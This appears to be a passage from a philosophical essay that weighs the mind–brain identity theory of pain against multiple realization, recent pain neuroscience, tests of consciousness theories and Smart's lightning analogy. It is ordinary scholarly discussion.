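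Another problem is how to draw the boundaries of the domains. In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*, Lewis imagined a Martian who has no C-fibres but whose feet contain small cavities that inflate when someone pinches him, and who then groans and pulls away. He also imagined a human madman whose pain comes on after moderate exercise on an empty stomach, and makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers. Lewis wanted to count both as being in pain. He proposed that a creature is in pain if it is in the state that plays the role of pain in the appropriate population, which is normally its own species. The madman is in the state that makes the rest of us wince, so he is in pain. But then two creatures could be in exactly the same physical state while only one is in pain, because they belong to different populations. Since Lewis also held that having pain and feeling pain are the same thing,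 whether a creature hurts would depend partly on what happens in others, which is hard to believe.

The third problem is that, as far as anyone knows, pains in different species lack the kind of physical similarity that temperatures in different systems have. If a gas at 300 kelvin and an empty oven at 300 kelvin can exchange energy, there is no net flow between them, and the entropy definition explains why. The temperature identities for particular domains are therefore special cases of a general one. We have no comparable test for a human's pain and an octopus's. Unless someone finds the physical similarity that Block asked for, the domain-by-domain identities leave open whether the two pains are one kind of thing or two kinds with one name, like jade, which can be either of two minerals.

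Kim was willing to accept the second possibility. He held that scientific kinds differ if their causal powers differ, and that a mental state has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it. On this view, human pain and octopus pain are different kinds if their physical bases differ enough. Each could still be identical to a physical kind, but pain would not be a single kind.

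### How common are real cases?

All of this assumes that Putnam's first premise is true, but Polger notes in his reassessment of Smart that Putnam's evidence for it was thin. To show that a single kind of pain has several physical bases, we would need evidence that mammals, reptiles and molluscs have the same kind of pain and that different kinds of brain process underlie it. The animals' very different appearance is hardly evidence that their brain processes differ in kind. By that reasoning, we could also conclude that they don't have the same kind of neurons.

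William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale suspect that the premise is appealing partly because philosophers describe mental states coarsely and brains finely. Philosophers call both an octopus and a person "hungry", but treat small differences between their brains as differences in kind. An octopus's hunger would probably turn out to differ from a person's if both were described in as much detail as the brains, and the brains might turn out to be alike if they were described as loosely as the hunger.

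In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro tried to specify what a real case of multiple realization requires. Two things must do the same job in different ways, and the differences must help to explain how each does it. In their phrase, the things must be "differently the same". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with corkscrews. A red corkscrew and a blue one are not two realizations of the corkscrew, because colour makes no difference to getting corks out. Neither are a steel one and an aluminium one of the same design, since both metals are rigid enough.

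They then argue that many well-known examples fail this test. In one experiment, researchers rerouted the nerves from young ferrets' eyes so that the signals reached the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. The ferrets could still see to some extent, but this fails as an example of one ability with two different physical bases, because they saw much less well than normal ferrets and their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy typical of visual cortex. The similarities and differences in sight therefore matched similarities and differences in the brain. In another example, a monkey loses the nerve supply from one part of its hand, and the patch of cortex that had served it begins to respond to another part, so the patch is now doing a different job.

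Polger and Shapiro accept that there are real cases of multiple realization. They count the camera-like eyes of mammals and the compound eyes of insects as one, though they had argued against this in an earlier paper. But they claim that such cases are too rare among mental states to show that functionalism is a better general theory than one that makes substantial use of identities.

Neuroscientists' habits also count in their favour. Researchers study vision in macaques to learn about vision in humans, which would make little sense if the two species saw by unrelated processes. John Bickle's example is the process by which short-term memories become lasting ones. Fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all use the same chain of signalling molecules for it, and by altering one protein in the chain, experimenters can produce animals whose short-term memory works but whose long-term memory doesn't.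 Ken Aizawa replied that the proteins differ somewhat between species. Polger uses memory as an example on the other side, since humans rely on the hippocampus for it and bees on structures called mushroom bodies. Whether different species share a process seems to depend on how closely one looks, as Bechtel and Mundale would predict.

Ronald Endicott complained that Polger and Shapiro's book contains few if any examples of actual mind–brain identities. Umut Baysan objected that it discusses only creatures that exist, when many philosophers care about those that could exist. Baysan's objection matters because Putnam's argument was partly about extraterrestrials. If identities cannot be merely contingent, as Kripke argued, even one possible creature that feels pain without the right brain process would refute the identity theory. Polger and Shapiro answer that claims about what is possible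 need evidence too, and that the best evidence would be many actual cases, which they think we lack. This reply is reasonable up to a point. We can easily imagine a silicon robot that behaves as if it were in pain, but whether it would be in pain is the point in dispute.

### What a type identity has to claim

A type identity for pain needs a brain process described at the right level of detail. If the description is too fine, no two pains will fit it, just as no two samples of nitrogen at 300 kelvin have molecules with exactly the same positions and speeds. The samples have the same temperature because their molecules have the same average kinetic energy. If the description is too coarse, it may fit creatures that feel nothing, or it may amount to "whatever state makes an animal avoid damage", which is a functional state. The theory needs a pattern of neural activity that scientists can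 recognize in differently built brains without first asking what it makes the animal do.

Polger thinks that identity theorists can admit much variation below the level of brain processes, because their claim that sensations are brain processes doesn't commit them to any view about how those processes relate to molecules. Smart took a similar line in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He expected his toothache today to be very like his toothache yesterday, quite like his wife's and somewhat like his cat's. He was less confident about an extraterrestrial's, but thought it might still be similar in some way, perhaps in the form of the waves. He compared such cases to hedges clipped into the shape of peacocks, which have the same overall shape but different arrangements of twigs.

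However, strict identity doesn't come in degrees the way similarity does. If pain is a certain pattern of brain activity, then a creature whose brain has only a similar pattern either has pain or doesn't, unless the word "pain" is vague. An identity theorist can say that the word is vague and that the pattern is vague in the same way, but she then has to accept that there may be no definite answer to whether some animals are in pain.

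She can also claim only that human pain is a certain brain process, which no discovery about octopuses could refute. This would still be a theoretical identity statement, like the one about temperature in a thin gas. It would be much less than Place, Feigl and Smart hoped for, because it wouldn't tell us what makes a state a pain. And it could still be false, since it requires a toothache, a burn and a migraine to share some brain process that is absent whenever nothing hurts.

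## What experiments have found about pain, consciousness and the brain

Nobody has found a brain process that occurs in every human pain and never occurs without one. But researchers have recorded from single nerve fibres in awake people, predicted pain ratings from brain activity, and caused and relieved pain by passing current into the brain. This work rules out C-fibre stimulation, the process philosophers have used as a placeholder, and gives some idea of what might replace it.

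### C-fibres

C-fibres are the thinnest nerve fibres in the body, and many of them run from the skin and other tissues to the spinal cord. They lack myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds up signals in thicker fibres. In *Coding of mechanical pain by myelinated and unmyelinated nociceptors*, Bouchatta, Thorell and colleagues (2026) recorded impulses from single fibres through a fine tungsten needle inserted into a nerve in volunteers' arms. C-fibres carried impulses at about one metre per second and the myelinated A-fibres at more than 30. At these speeds, a signal from the foot takes about a second to reach the spinal cord by C-fibre and a few hundredths of a second by A-fibre. This is why stubbing a toe causes a sharp pain first and then a duller ache.

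Some C-fibres are nociceptors, which respond to stimuli strong enough to threaten tissue, but others are not involved in pain. Bouchatta and colleagues recorded nine C-fibres, and three of them responded to forces of 1.6 millinewtons or less, roughly the weight of six grains of rice.

The clearest evidence against identifying pain with C-fibre stimulation comes from people born unable to feel pain. *Defining the Functional Role of NaV1.7 in Human Nociception* describes recordings from 38 C-fibres in three of them. Ten of the fibres were temperature sensors, five responded to light touch, and 23 carried signals outwards from the spinal cord to the body. None of the fibres was a nociceptor. If pain were C-fibre stimulation, a gentle stroke on the arm would hurt these three people, because it stimulates their touch-sensitive C-fibres.

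Nociceptors can fire without causing pain, which counts against identifying pain with their firing. According to *Central sensitization and pain hypersensitivity*, most people find a light pinprick sharp but not painful, although recordings show that it makes nociceptors in the skin fire.

Pain also occurs without C-fibre activity. Bouchatta and colleagues sent weak electrical pulses through their needle into a single A-fibre, and the volunteer felt a "sharp-stinging" pain at the spot on the skin that the fibre served. They also mention two people who had lost their fastest A-fibres but whose C-fibres still worked. Pressure hurt these two less than it hurts other people.

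People can be in pain with no injury. *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain* lists fibromyalgia, chronic migraine and some back pain as conditions in which doctors may find no bodily damage, and adds that pain can persist after an injury has healed. *Don't tell me, show me* reproduces the notes that the International Association for the Study of Pain attached to its 2020 definition of pain. According to one note, we cannot infer pain solely from activity in sensory neurons.

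Pain can occur without C-fibre stimulation, and C-fibre stimulation can occur without pain, so the two are not identical. Philosophers who ask us to imagine C-fibres firing without pain are describing something that happens every day. This does not count against Place, Feigl or Smart, who were looking for a process in the brain, because C-fibres are in the peripheral nerves.

### Reading pain from brain activity

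Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow changes in neural activity. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, combined six fMRI datasets from China, the United States and South Korea, with 1,046 participants who rated the pain they felt from a laser, a hot probe or pressure. Among 399 people who received laser pulses of the same energy, average ratings ranged from 0.8 to 9.9 on a scale from 0 to 10.

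People who gave higher ratings tended to show stronger responses in many brain areas, including the insula, a region of cortex folded beneath the side of the brain. Zhang and colleagues trained a computer model to predict ratings from these responses. In tests, its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.20 to 0.56, depending on the dataset. The model therefore accounts for only about 4 to 31 per cent of the variation between people.

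Touches, sounds and flashes of light activated largely the same areas as the painful stimuli, so activity in those areas doesn't by itself indicate pain. It may partly reflect that something has caught the person's attention. But Zhang and colleagues also mapped where activity rose with a person's *sensitivity* to each kind of stimulus, and these maps differed. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the pain map's overlap was 0.18 with the touch map, 0.01 with the hearing map and 0.006 with the vision map. This suggests that some of the activity relates specifically to pain, though it takes several hundred participants to detect it reliably.

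Results from electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, are mixed. In a study of 59 people, *Trial-Level Time-frequency EEG Desynchronization as a Neural Marker of Pain* (2025), a drop in the strength of one brain rhythm over the front and middle of the head distinguished painful trials from painless ones, and the size of the drop correlated with the person's pain rating. Chronic pain has been harder to measure with EEG. *Exploring electroencephalographic chronic pain biomarkers* trained a model to predict patients' pain levels from connections between brain areas. Its predictions correlated with patients' reports at 0.16 within the original dataset and 0.06, close to zero, in seven others. Laboratory pain is probably easier to detect than chronic pain because experimenters control when it starts and stops.

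Electrodes inside the brain have done much better, one patient at a time. The University of California, San Francisco's *From chronic pain to Parkinson's, 4 ways DBS is changing care* describes how Prasad Shirvalkar, a pain specialist there, matched signals from implanted electrodes with patients' own pain logs in 2023 and used the signals to predict when the patients would be in pain. His group then ran a trial, reported in *Personalized, closed-loop deep brain stimulation for chronic pain*, in six people whose pain from nerve damage had resisted treatment. The researchers recorded from many sites in each patient's brain for ten days, then implanted permanent devices in five of the six. They could predict each patient's pain with high accuracy, in hospital and at home.

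The signals are stable within a patient. *Human intracranial signal stability tracks anatomical accuracy after electrode reimplantation* (Leriche, Wozny and colleagues, 2026) compared recordings from the temporary and permanent electrodes, which were implanted weeks or months apart. At all 17 sites, the frequency of the main rhythm differed by less than one cycle per second. *Stable insular spectral patterns underlie dynamic pain encoding in chronic neuropathic pain* (Liu, Quigg and colleagues, 2026) found stable patterns in the insula of six other patients, recorded for a total of 34 days, even though their pain changed markedly from day to day.

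The useful sites vary between patients, however. Leriche and colleagues list a site in the right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, for all five patients. The other sites included the caudate nucleus in three patients, the globus pallidus in one and part of the frontal cortex in another.

A type identity theorist can still defend the theory, because a signal can be a good guide to pain without being the pain. Franklin could tell from his bells when his rod was charged, but the ringing was not the charge. Perhaps the same process occurs in all five patients and leaves its clearest traces in different places. This is so far unconfirmed, and the evidence fits equally well with the view that their pains are different processes.

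### Causing and relieving pain

Neurosurgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. Researchers can also use the electrodes to stimulate parts of the brain and ask patients what they feel. Patients rarely report pain. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* cites a 2012 analysis of 164 patients in which only 60 of 4,160 stimulations caused pain. According to *The Role of the Insular Cortex in Pain*, the insula and the neighbouring secondary somatosensory cortex are the only parts of the cortex where stimulation is known to cause pain.

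Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, stimulated the insula in 50 patients by passing current between neighbouring electrodes. They counted a reported feeling only if it occurred during real stimulation but not during a sham, recurred when they repeated the stimulation, and grew stronger when they raised the current. Stimulation caused pain or heat at 56 pairs of electrodes, in 15 patients. Most of these pairs were in the upper rear part of the insula. Patients often felt the sensation in one part of the body, such as a hand, and when they mentioned a side, it was almost always the side opposite the electrodes. Some sites produced only pain, others nearby produced warmth or tingling, and only sites further forward produced anxiety.

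Stimulation can also relieve pain. The San Francisco researchers programmed their implants to respond to each patient's pain signals, and the implants worked better than sham stimulation for up to three and a half years. According to Pain News Network's *Experimental Brain Implant Gives Long-Term Relief from Chronic Pain*, the implants adjusted the current when a patient felt pain and switched off during sleep. Sanders (2026), in *Personalized brain stimulation can ease chronic pain*, reports lasting relief in three patients after a week of mapping. The number of patients is very small, but the comparison with sham stimulation makes it unlikely that the relief was only a placebo effect.

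These experiments show that activity in certain places affects pain, which correlations alone could not show. They don't show that the pain *is* the activity in the rear of the insula. Bouchatta and colleagues also caused pain with a small current in a nerve in the arm, and nobody concludes that the pain was an impulse in the arm. Stimulating the insula, like stimulating the nerve, sets off further activity elsewhere. To identify pain with a process in the insula, researchers would have to show that the pain doesn't depend on later activity in other parts of the brain, and they haven't done so.

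Franklin could directly test the charge he had collected from a storm, whereas all the measurements above ultimately depend on what patients say. *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management* notes that, as a result, there is no standard for checking an automatic pain detector in infants and unconscious patients.

### Two theories of consciousness in one experiment

Other researchers look for the neural correlates of consciousness, the minimum brain activity sufficient for a given experience, such as a pain or the sight of a face. These are hard to separate from the correlates of things that usually accompany experience, such as paying attention or preparing to report it.

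The largest test so far tested two theories of consciousness against each other. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain suddenly amplifies information about it and broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, playing a central part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself as a whole, and in humans that network is probably towards the back of the cortex.

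Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Nature* on behalf of the Cogitate Consortium, under the title *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Supporters of both theories had agreed beforehand on the experiment, what each theory predicted and what would count as failure. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

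The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They watched for a few rare targets, so that the researchers could focus on pictures that people saw clearly but didn't have to respond to. The researchers scanned 120 participants with fMRI, measured the brain's magnetic fields in 102 with magnetoencephalography, and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of 34 patients.

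The researchers tested three predictions.

- **Where the content is.** From the electrodes at the back of the brain, a computer could tell whether someone was looking at a face or an object more than 95 per cent of the time. From the prefrontal electrodes it managed about 70 per cent, where guessing would give 50. But it could tell which way a face was turned only from the back of the brain. People plainly see which way a face is turned, so this counts against workspace theory.
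- **How long it lasts.** Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. Many of the 655 prefrontal electrodes responded to the appearance, but none showed both bursts in the predicted pattern. Integrated information theory predicted activity at the back of the brain for as long as the picture was in view, and 25 of 657 electrodes there showed it. However, information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, even if the face was still on the screen.
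- **Which areas work in step.** Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized while the person saw the picture. They synchronized only briefly, and not in the fast rhythm that the theory requires. The agreed measure didn't support workspace theory's prediction of a short period of synchrony with the prefrontal cortex either, although a different measure did find some.

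Ferrante and colleagues conclude that their results challenge central claims of both global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the consortium declined to name a winner, and workspace theorists have since published their own interpretation of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test in monkeys and mice.

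Both theories can survive these failures because, as Ferrante and colleagues point out, the experiment tested where in the brain each theory places consciousness, and theorists could change the location while keeping the core idea. Physicists argue only about what sets lightning off, whereas neuroscientists still disagree about which brain process matters for consciousness. Even if one theory had passed every test, the experiment would have established only a correlation, because, as Smart saw, an epiphenomenalist would expect the same recordings.

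### A theory that says "is"

Most neuroscientists claim no more than correlation. Workspace theorists typically write that consciousness "arises from" broadcasting, which normally implies that the two are distinct. Integrated information theory is the main exception. *What are Conscious Sensations?*, which uses "lightning IS an electric discharge" as its model of a real identity, describes how the theory's wording changed. In 2004 the theory's founder, Giulio Tononi, wrote that consciousness "corresponds to" the capacity to integrate information, and by 2008 he was writing that consciousness *is* integrated information.

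In its current version, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, the theory starts from experience and works towards the physical world.

1. It lists properties that every experience has. For instance, every experience is integrated. Someone who sees a red ball has one experience of a red ball, and not one of redness beside another of roundness.
2. For each property, it infers what a physical system must be like to have it. A system corresponding to an integrated experience must affect itself in ways that its parts, taken separately, could not. The theory has a measure of this, called phi (Φ).
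3. From the ways in which the parts of the system affect one another, alone and in combination, it derives a "Φ-structure", and it identifies the experience with this structure, property by property.

This differs from what Place and Smart proposed. Under the theory, the experience is identical with a structure of causes and effects, and the brain is only the thing that has that structure. The theory applies in principle to any physical system, so it allows for multiple realization.

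*The consciousness-first commitment of integrated information theory* (Hendren, 2026) defends the theory's identity between experiences and Φ-structures against Signorelli, Cea and Prentner. They object that, compared with "water is H2O", the identity explains things in the wrong direction. Chemists explain water by something more basic, which reveals what water really is, whereas integrated information theory treats the experience as basic and explains it by something less basic. Hendren accepts the contrast but thinks it is justified, because we know our own experience immediately and everything else by inference. Hendren concludes that a Φ-structure gives us a new view of an experience without revealing its true nature.

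If the theory means strict identity, though, the dispute is partly confused. Water and H2O are one thing, so neither can be more basic than the other, though one description can be more informative. Hendren comes close to saying this when he calls the experience and the structure equally primary. But we accept the chemical description because it explains why water boils, dissolves salt and conducts electricity, and a description in terms of a Φ-structure would have to explain features of experience in a similar way.

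Researchers are trying to do this for the experiences of space, time and objects, whose structure people can partly describe by introspection. Hendren leaves pain for later because it is notoriously hard to break down in this way. The theory asserts that a pain is a Φ-structure, but nobody can yet say which one. As McCauley and Bechtel argued, that is a reasonable way to begin a research programme, but Franklin already had evidence from his experiments with Leyden jars when he declared it demonstrated that lightning is electrical.

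### Lightning and pain compared

The last row of the table concerns Place's own test, whether the scientific account explains what people ordinarily observe.

| | Lightning | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| **Correlation** | Each bright stroke comes with a surge of current that instruments can measure. | Brain activity predicts pain ratings loosely across people. It predicts them well within single patients, but from sites that vary. |
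| **Intervention** | Metal rods and wires divert lightning as they divert other currents. Charge from a storm behaves like charge from a glass globe. | Current in the rear of the insula can cause pain, and stimulation deep in the brain can relieve it. |
| **A specified mechanism** | Ice particles separate charge, a leader forms, and a return stroke heats the air. Physicists still disagree about what starts the leader. | Physiologists know in outline how signals travel from the skin to the brain. They have no agreed account of which process there is the pain. |
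| **An explanation of the everyday observations** | The hot channel explains the flash, its sudden expansion explains the thunder, and the current explains the split trees. | The speeds of nerve fibres explain why a stubbed toe hurts twice. Nobody has explained in neural terms why it hurts at all. |

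## Where the look of lightning goes, and why pain is different

Physicists explain the light that a lightning flash sends to a person's retina but not how the flash looks to her, and nobody counts this as a gap in the theory of lightning.

Smart specified that by "lightning" he meant the publicly observable physical object and not a "visual sense-datum" of it, which is the patch of brightness that a person seems to have before her mind when she sees a flash. On his view, the public object is the discharge, and its look is a brain state that the discharge causes in whoever is watching.

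Smart was making two claims here. The first is that the look of lightning isn't the lightning, which is hard to deny. The same flash may dazzle a woman on a hilltop and look dim to a man behind a curtain, while the discharge has a single peak current. The second is that the look is a state of the brain. This is the identity theory applied to a visual experience, and the electrical theory of lightning doesn't support it. A physicist who was also a dualist could accept the textbook account of leaders and return strokes and still hold that the look of the flash occurs in the soul.

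### Moving appearances into the observer

Scientists have treated heat, sound and colour in the same way. If someone keeps one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into a bowl of lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The water in the bowl has only one temperature, so neither feeling can be the temperature.

In a book review for The New York Review of Books, Nagel describes modern physics as the result of many such moves. Scientists arrived at a world that anyone can measure by "peeling off" the way things appear to human beings and assigning it to the mind. Nagel points out that they could reduce heat to molecular motion (explain it as nothing but that more basic thing) only because they deliberately left out the feeling of heat.

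Smart found colour harder to explain. An objector could say that lightning is a yellow flash, but yellow doesn't appear in a physicist's description of a discharge. Smart answered by explaining colour words in terms of how people sort things. To call something red is roughly to say that a normal observer couldn't easily pick it out of a heap of geranium petals but could pick it out of a heap of lettuce leaves. One observer is more normal than another if she can make distinctions that he can't, such as telling lettuce from cabbage. On this account, the flash is yellow because of how people would sort it, so physicists haven't missed one of its properties.

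Smart came to think this account was too behaviourist, because two people might sort everything the same way even though the colours looked reversed to one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later treated colours as objective properties of things, which we identify by how we sort them. On both accounts, how yellow looks is a fact about the observer.

Suppose neuroscientists identify pain with a certain brain process. If they follow the pattern of lightning, the process is the thing itself and its appearance is an effect on an observer. The process may, for example, look like a patch of colour to a doctor reading a scan, and that look belongs to the doctor's experience. But the hurtfulness of the pain is how things are for the patient, not how the process appears to an onlooker. Moving the hurtfulness into the patient's mind changes nothing, because it was already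 there.

If the brain process caused the hurtfulness, as lightning causes its look, it would be the cause of the pain, not the pain itself.

### Nagel's Martian

Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, built an argument on this difference. He holds that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like, for that organism, to be it. Bats find their way by the echoes of their own shrieks, a sense unlike any of ours. A zoologist can learn as much as she likes about a bat's nervous system and still form only a sketchy idea of what this is like for the bat. Nagel concludes that facts about experience belong to a point of view, but not that they are private to one individual. One person can know a good deal about another's toothache because the two are similar enough for one to take up the other's point of view.

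A Martian scientist without sight could understand lightning as a physical phenomenon, though he would never grasp the human concept of lightning or its place in the world as we see it. He could do this because lightning exists outside our point of view, even though we see it from there. We can set aside how lightning looks to us, describe it by its more general effects, and still be talking about the same thing. Doing so brings us closer to what lightning is.

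Nagel argues that the same move takes us further from an experience. He asks what would be left of what it is like to be a bat if we removed the bat's viewpoint.

Nagel thought that we don't yet have any idea how materialism could be true, but he did not conclude that it is false. An ancient Greek who heard that matter is energy would have understood the word "is", but without the theory he couldn't have understood the claim. We might even have evidence for a claim we don't understand. If someone locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later, she has reason to believe that the butterfly was once the caterpillar, even if she has no idea how it changed.

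A materialist can answer that a Martian studying a human brain would observe the pain itself and would lack only the concept of pain that people get from being in pain. Later materialists developed this into a theory of phenomenal concepts. But the comparison with lightning doesn't support this answer, because the Martian doesn't need a special concept to learn what lightning is.

In the fiftieth-anniversary edition of *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (2024) still denies that reductions within physics can serve as a model for consciousness, but he also resists dualism. He suspects that a pain and its neural conditions are inseparable aspects of one state, mental from the inside and physiological from the outside, and that nobody yet has a concept of this state. His view is closer to Feigl's than to Smart's, since he thinks a purely physical description of the state would be incomplete.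 He calls the proposal "pure speculation".

### Searle's trivial difference

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle accepts that consciousness can't be reduced in the usual way but thinks little follows from this. He compares "It's hot in this room" with "I am in pain". In both cases, physical events involving air molecules or neurons cause a feeling.

According to Searle, we say that heat is molecular motion because we are mainly interested in the causes, so we redefine "heat" to cover them and stop using the word for the feeling. We could likewise define "pain" as the neural activity that causes painful feelings. That would reduce pain as successfully as we have reduced heat, but it would leave painful feelings unreduced, just as feelings of heat are now. We don't do this because the feeling of pain is what interests us. For consciousness, he writes, "the appearance is the reality",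 so we can't separate the two.

Searle is right that the reduction of heat left the feeling of heat unreduced, but he exaggerates the role of definitions. When Franklin charged a jar from a storm, people already used the word "lightning" for something that split steeples as well as lighting up the sky. By finding out what did this, he found out what lightning was, without redefining the word. Searle's account fits colour better, because people identify colours almost entirely by how they look.

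It is also unclear what Searle means by calling the feeling irreducible. *Searle on consciousness and dualism* accuses him of equivocating when he calls the irreducibility trivial. If he means only that we decline to redefine a word, the irreducibility is trivial, but it has no bearing on whether the feeling is a brain process. The irreducibility is not trivial if he means that no physical description could cover the feeling. Searle still insists that the feeling is a physical feature of the brain. Nagel replies in his review that being objective is part of being physical, and that Searle has reworded an essentially dualist claim.

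### Is a pain nothing but its feel?

Nagel and Searle both assume that a pain has no appearance separate from the pain itself. Kripke used this assumption in an argument about what is possible. Whiting (2016) defends it at length in *On the Appearance and Reality of Mind*, on the grounds that every conscious state is identical with the way it feels, so a pain is nothing more than its painful feel.

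On this doctrine, people can still be wrong about their pains. Whiting distinguishes how a state feels from what the person who has it is inclined to judge about it, and a patient who is bad at describing sensations may call a dull pain sharp. So we can't refute the doctrine by showing that people misdescribe their pains.

Smart could accept that a pain is its feel and add that the feel is a brain process. He would have more trouble with Whiting's further claim that feels are "felt in their entirety", which means that every part of a pain is felt. A brain process has many parts that nobody feels, such as the release of a chemical at a single synapse. So if Whiting is right, then by Leibniz's law no such process is a pain.

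An identity theorist therefore has to say that pains have parts or features that the sufferer doesn't feel. This isn't absurd, because a patient who notices no unfelt part of her pain wouldn't notice one if it were there. Place had already held that an experience may have properties unknown to the person having it. Still, the patient does know something about her pain, and the identity theorist has to explain what she knows without bringing in anything non-physical.

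### Max Black's objection

The objection that Smart attributed to Max Black, and that he called the most subtle he had considered, concerns this point. Black was willing to suppose that a pain is the same event as a brain process, and asked about the properties of that event. His argument can be set out like this:

1. "This pain is brain process B" is informative. A rational person can understand both expressions and doubt that they stand for one thing.
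2. This is possible only if she picks the thing out in two ways, by means of two different properties, as people do with Venus.
3. "Brain process B" picks the thing out by its neural properties.
4. "This pain" must pick it out by some property that isn't neural. Otherwise she could have worked out the identity without any observation.
5. The only candidate seems to be how the process feels to her, which is a phenomenal property.
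6. So the process has a phenomenal property that isn't one of its neural properties.

The conclusion is property dualism, the view that some physical events also have non-physical properties. Smart would not welcome this, because even without non-physical events he would still need laws connecting neural properties to non-physical ones, and these laws would dangle from the rest of science just as badly.

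The same argument doesn't show that lightning is something other than an electrical discharge. People pick lightning out by its look, and "looking like that to human beings" isn't on a physicist's list of the properties of a discharge. But a discharge has this property only because of how its light affects people with certain kinds of eyes and brains. We can explain the look by describing the light and the people, and anything still unexplained is about the people rather than the discharge.

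Nagel similarly argued that if "pain" referred to a brain process in the way "lightning" refers to a discharge, we would pick out the process by its effects on us, and those effects would be further subjective events that we would still have to explain. The usual way to avoid this is to say that "pain" refers to whatever causes certain behaviour, but Nagel thought this was a false account of the word.

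### Smart's "something going on"

Polger points out that many philosophers today would object to the second step of the argument, because they don't think a word must apply to things through conditions its users associate with it. Smart accepted this step but denied that the property by which we pick out a sensation has to be phenomenal.

Smart proposed that someone who reports a yellowish-orange after-image is saying roughly that there is "something going on which is like what is going on when" she is awake, has her eyes open and really sees an orange in good light. Her report describes an orange and the conditions for seeing it, but it describes the event in her only as resembling another event. Presumably someone who reports a stabbing pain is saying that what is going on in him is like what goes on when somebody sticks a pin into him.

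Smart called such descriptions topic-neutral, a term he adapted from Ryle. Ryle applied it to words such as "if", "not" and "because", which don't reveal whether a conversation is about geology or theology. Smart used it more narrowly, for expressions such as "going on" and "intermittent", which leave open whether the thing described is physical or non-physical. On this account, an ancient Greek peasant could report his sensations without committing himself to materialism or dualism. The account also explains why people struggle to describe the feel of an experience. They report that experiences are alike without mentioning the properties that make them alike.

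Polger stresses that Smart was claiming that our talk about sensations is already neutral, not offering a neutral translation of it. A translation wouldn't show that experiences lack non-physical orange qualities, because even if they had such qualities, we could refer to those qualities neutrally, as the ones that typically occur when we see an orange.

Smart thought his reply depended on whether we can report that two things are alike without being able to say in what respect. He wasn't sure that we can, but we often seem to. We may see at once that two cousins look alike without realizing that their jaws are the reason. Similarly, a person's brain might respond to a resemblance between two of its own processes and lead her to report it, although she knows nothing about neurons.

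It is harder to believe that she reports only a resemblance. David Chalmers objects, in an argument Smart discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that "something going on" is either too broad or too narrow. Read broadly, it covers the beating of her heart, which is also going on when she sees an orange. If we restrict it to experiences, Smart's conclusion no longer follows, because we have brought back the notion that the neutral description was meant to avoid.

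Smart answered that the report is about what *typically* goes on when she sees an orange, whereas her heart beats at other times too. But suppose a surgeon pushes a needle into the hand of a patient under general anaesthetic. Nociceptors in the hand fire, as they would if he were awake, and they seldom fire like this unless something is damaging the hand. So something is going on in the patient that is like what typically goes on when someone pricks him, yet he isn't in pain.

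Smart could rule out this case by requiring the event to be in the brain, but then the description would no longer be neutral. He could instead require that the event be the one that causes the person's reports and other reactions. His account would then be a definition by causes and effects, like Lewis's, and would face the same objection, that a state could have the right causes and effects without hurting.

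David Rosenthal objects that experiences have distinctively mental properties, and that we lose these if we treat them as neither physical nor mental. Smart replied that a topic-neutral description can apply to things of both kinds, as arithmetic does, so it doesn't exclude the mental. He is right that we don't deny something by leaving it open. If I say that somebody telephoned, I'm not denying that it was the doctor.

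But people usually say "somebody telephoned" when they don't know who it was. Someone with a migraine seems to know more than that something is going on in her like what went on last month. She knows how it feels, and this seems to be how she can tell that it is like last month's migraine.

### Nothing green in the head

Place and Smart thought that misunderstanding reports of experience led many people to resist the identity theory. People who commit what Place called the phenomenological fallacy take these reports to describe things on an inner screen.

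Place argued that children first learn to recognize and describe objects, and only later learn to describe their experiences, by mentioning the objects that normally cause them. He traced the phenomenological fallacy to the mistaken belief that we learn in the opposite order, first describing how things look, sound and feel and then inferring what they are really like. He concluded that the "phenomenal properties" of things on an inner screen are a myth.

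Smart used the same idea to answer the objection that an after-image can't be a brain process, because brain processes are in physical space and after-images aren't. He agreed that the after-image isn't a brain process, but said his theory was about the experience of having an after-image. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares after-images to the average plumber, about whom we can say true things even though he isn't one of the plumbers.

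This is a good answer to any argument that starts from an inner object with a colour, a shape or a position, but it doesn't answer arguments about the experience itself. Having a green after-image is different from having a red one, and would be even if nobody had words for the difference. Place explained where we get the words, but no fact about how we learn to use them shows that there is nothing for them to describe. Black's objection doesn't depend on an inner screen, because it concerns a property of the process itself, which the identity theorist already believes in.

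Pain is a harder case than colour. The recipe for colour works because we mention a property that something outside us has, such as the orange colour of an orange. A pin isn't painful in the way that an orange is orange, so we can't say that someone in pain is describing her experience by borrowing a property from the pin.

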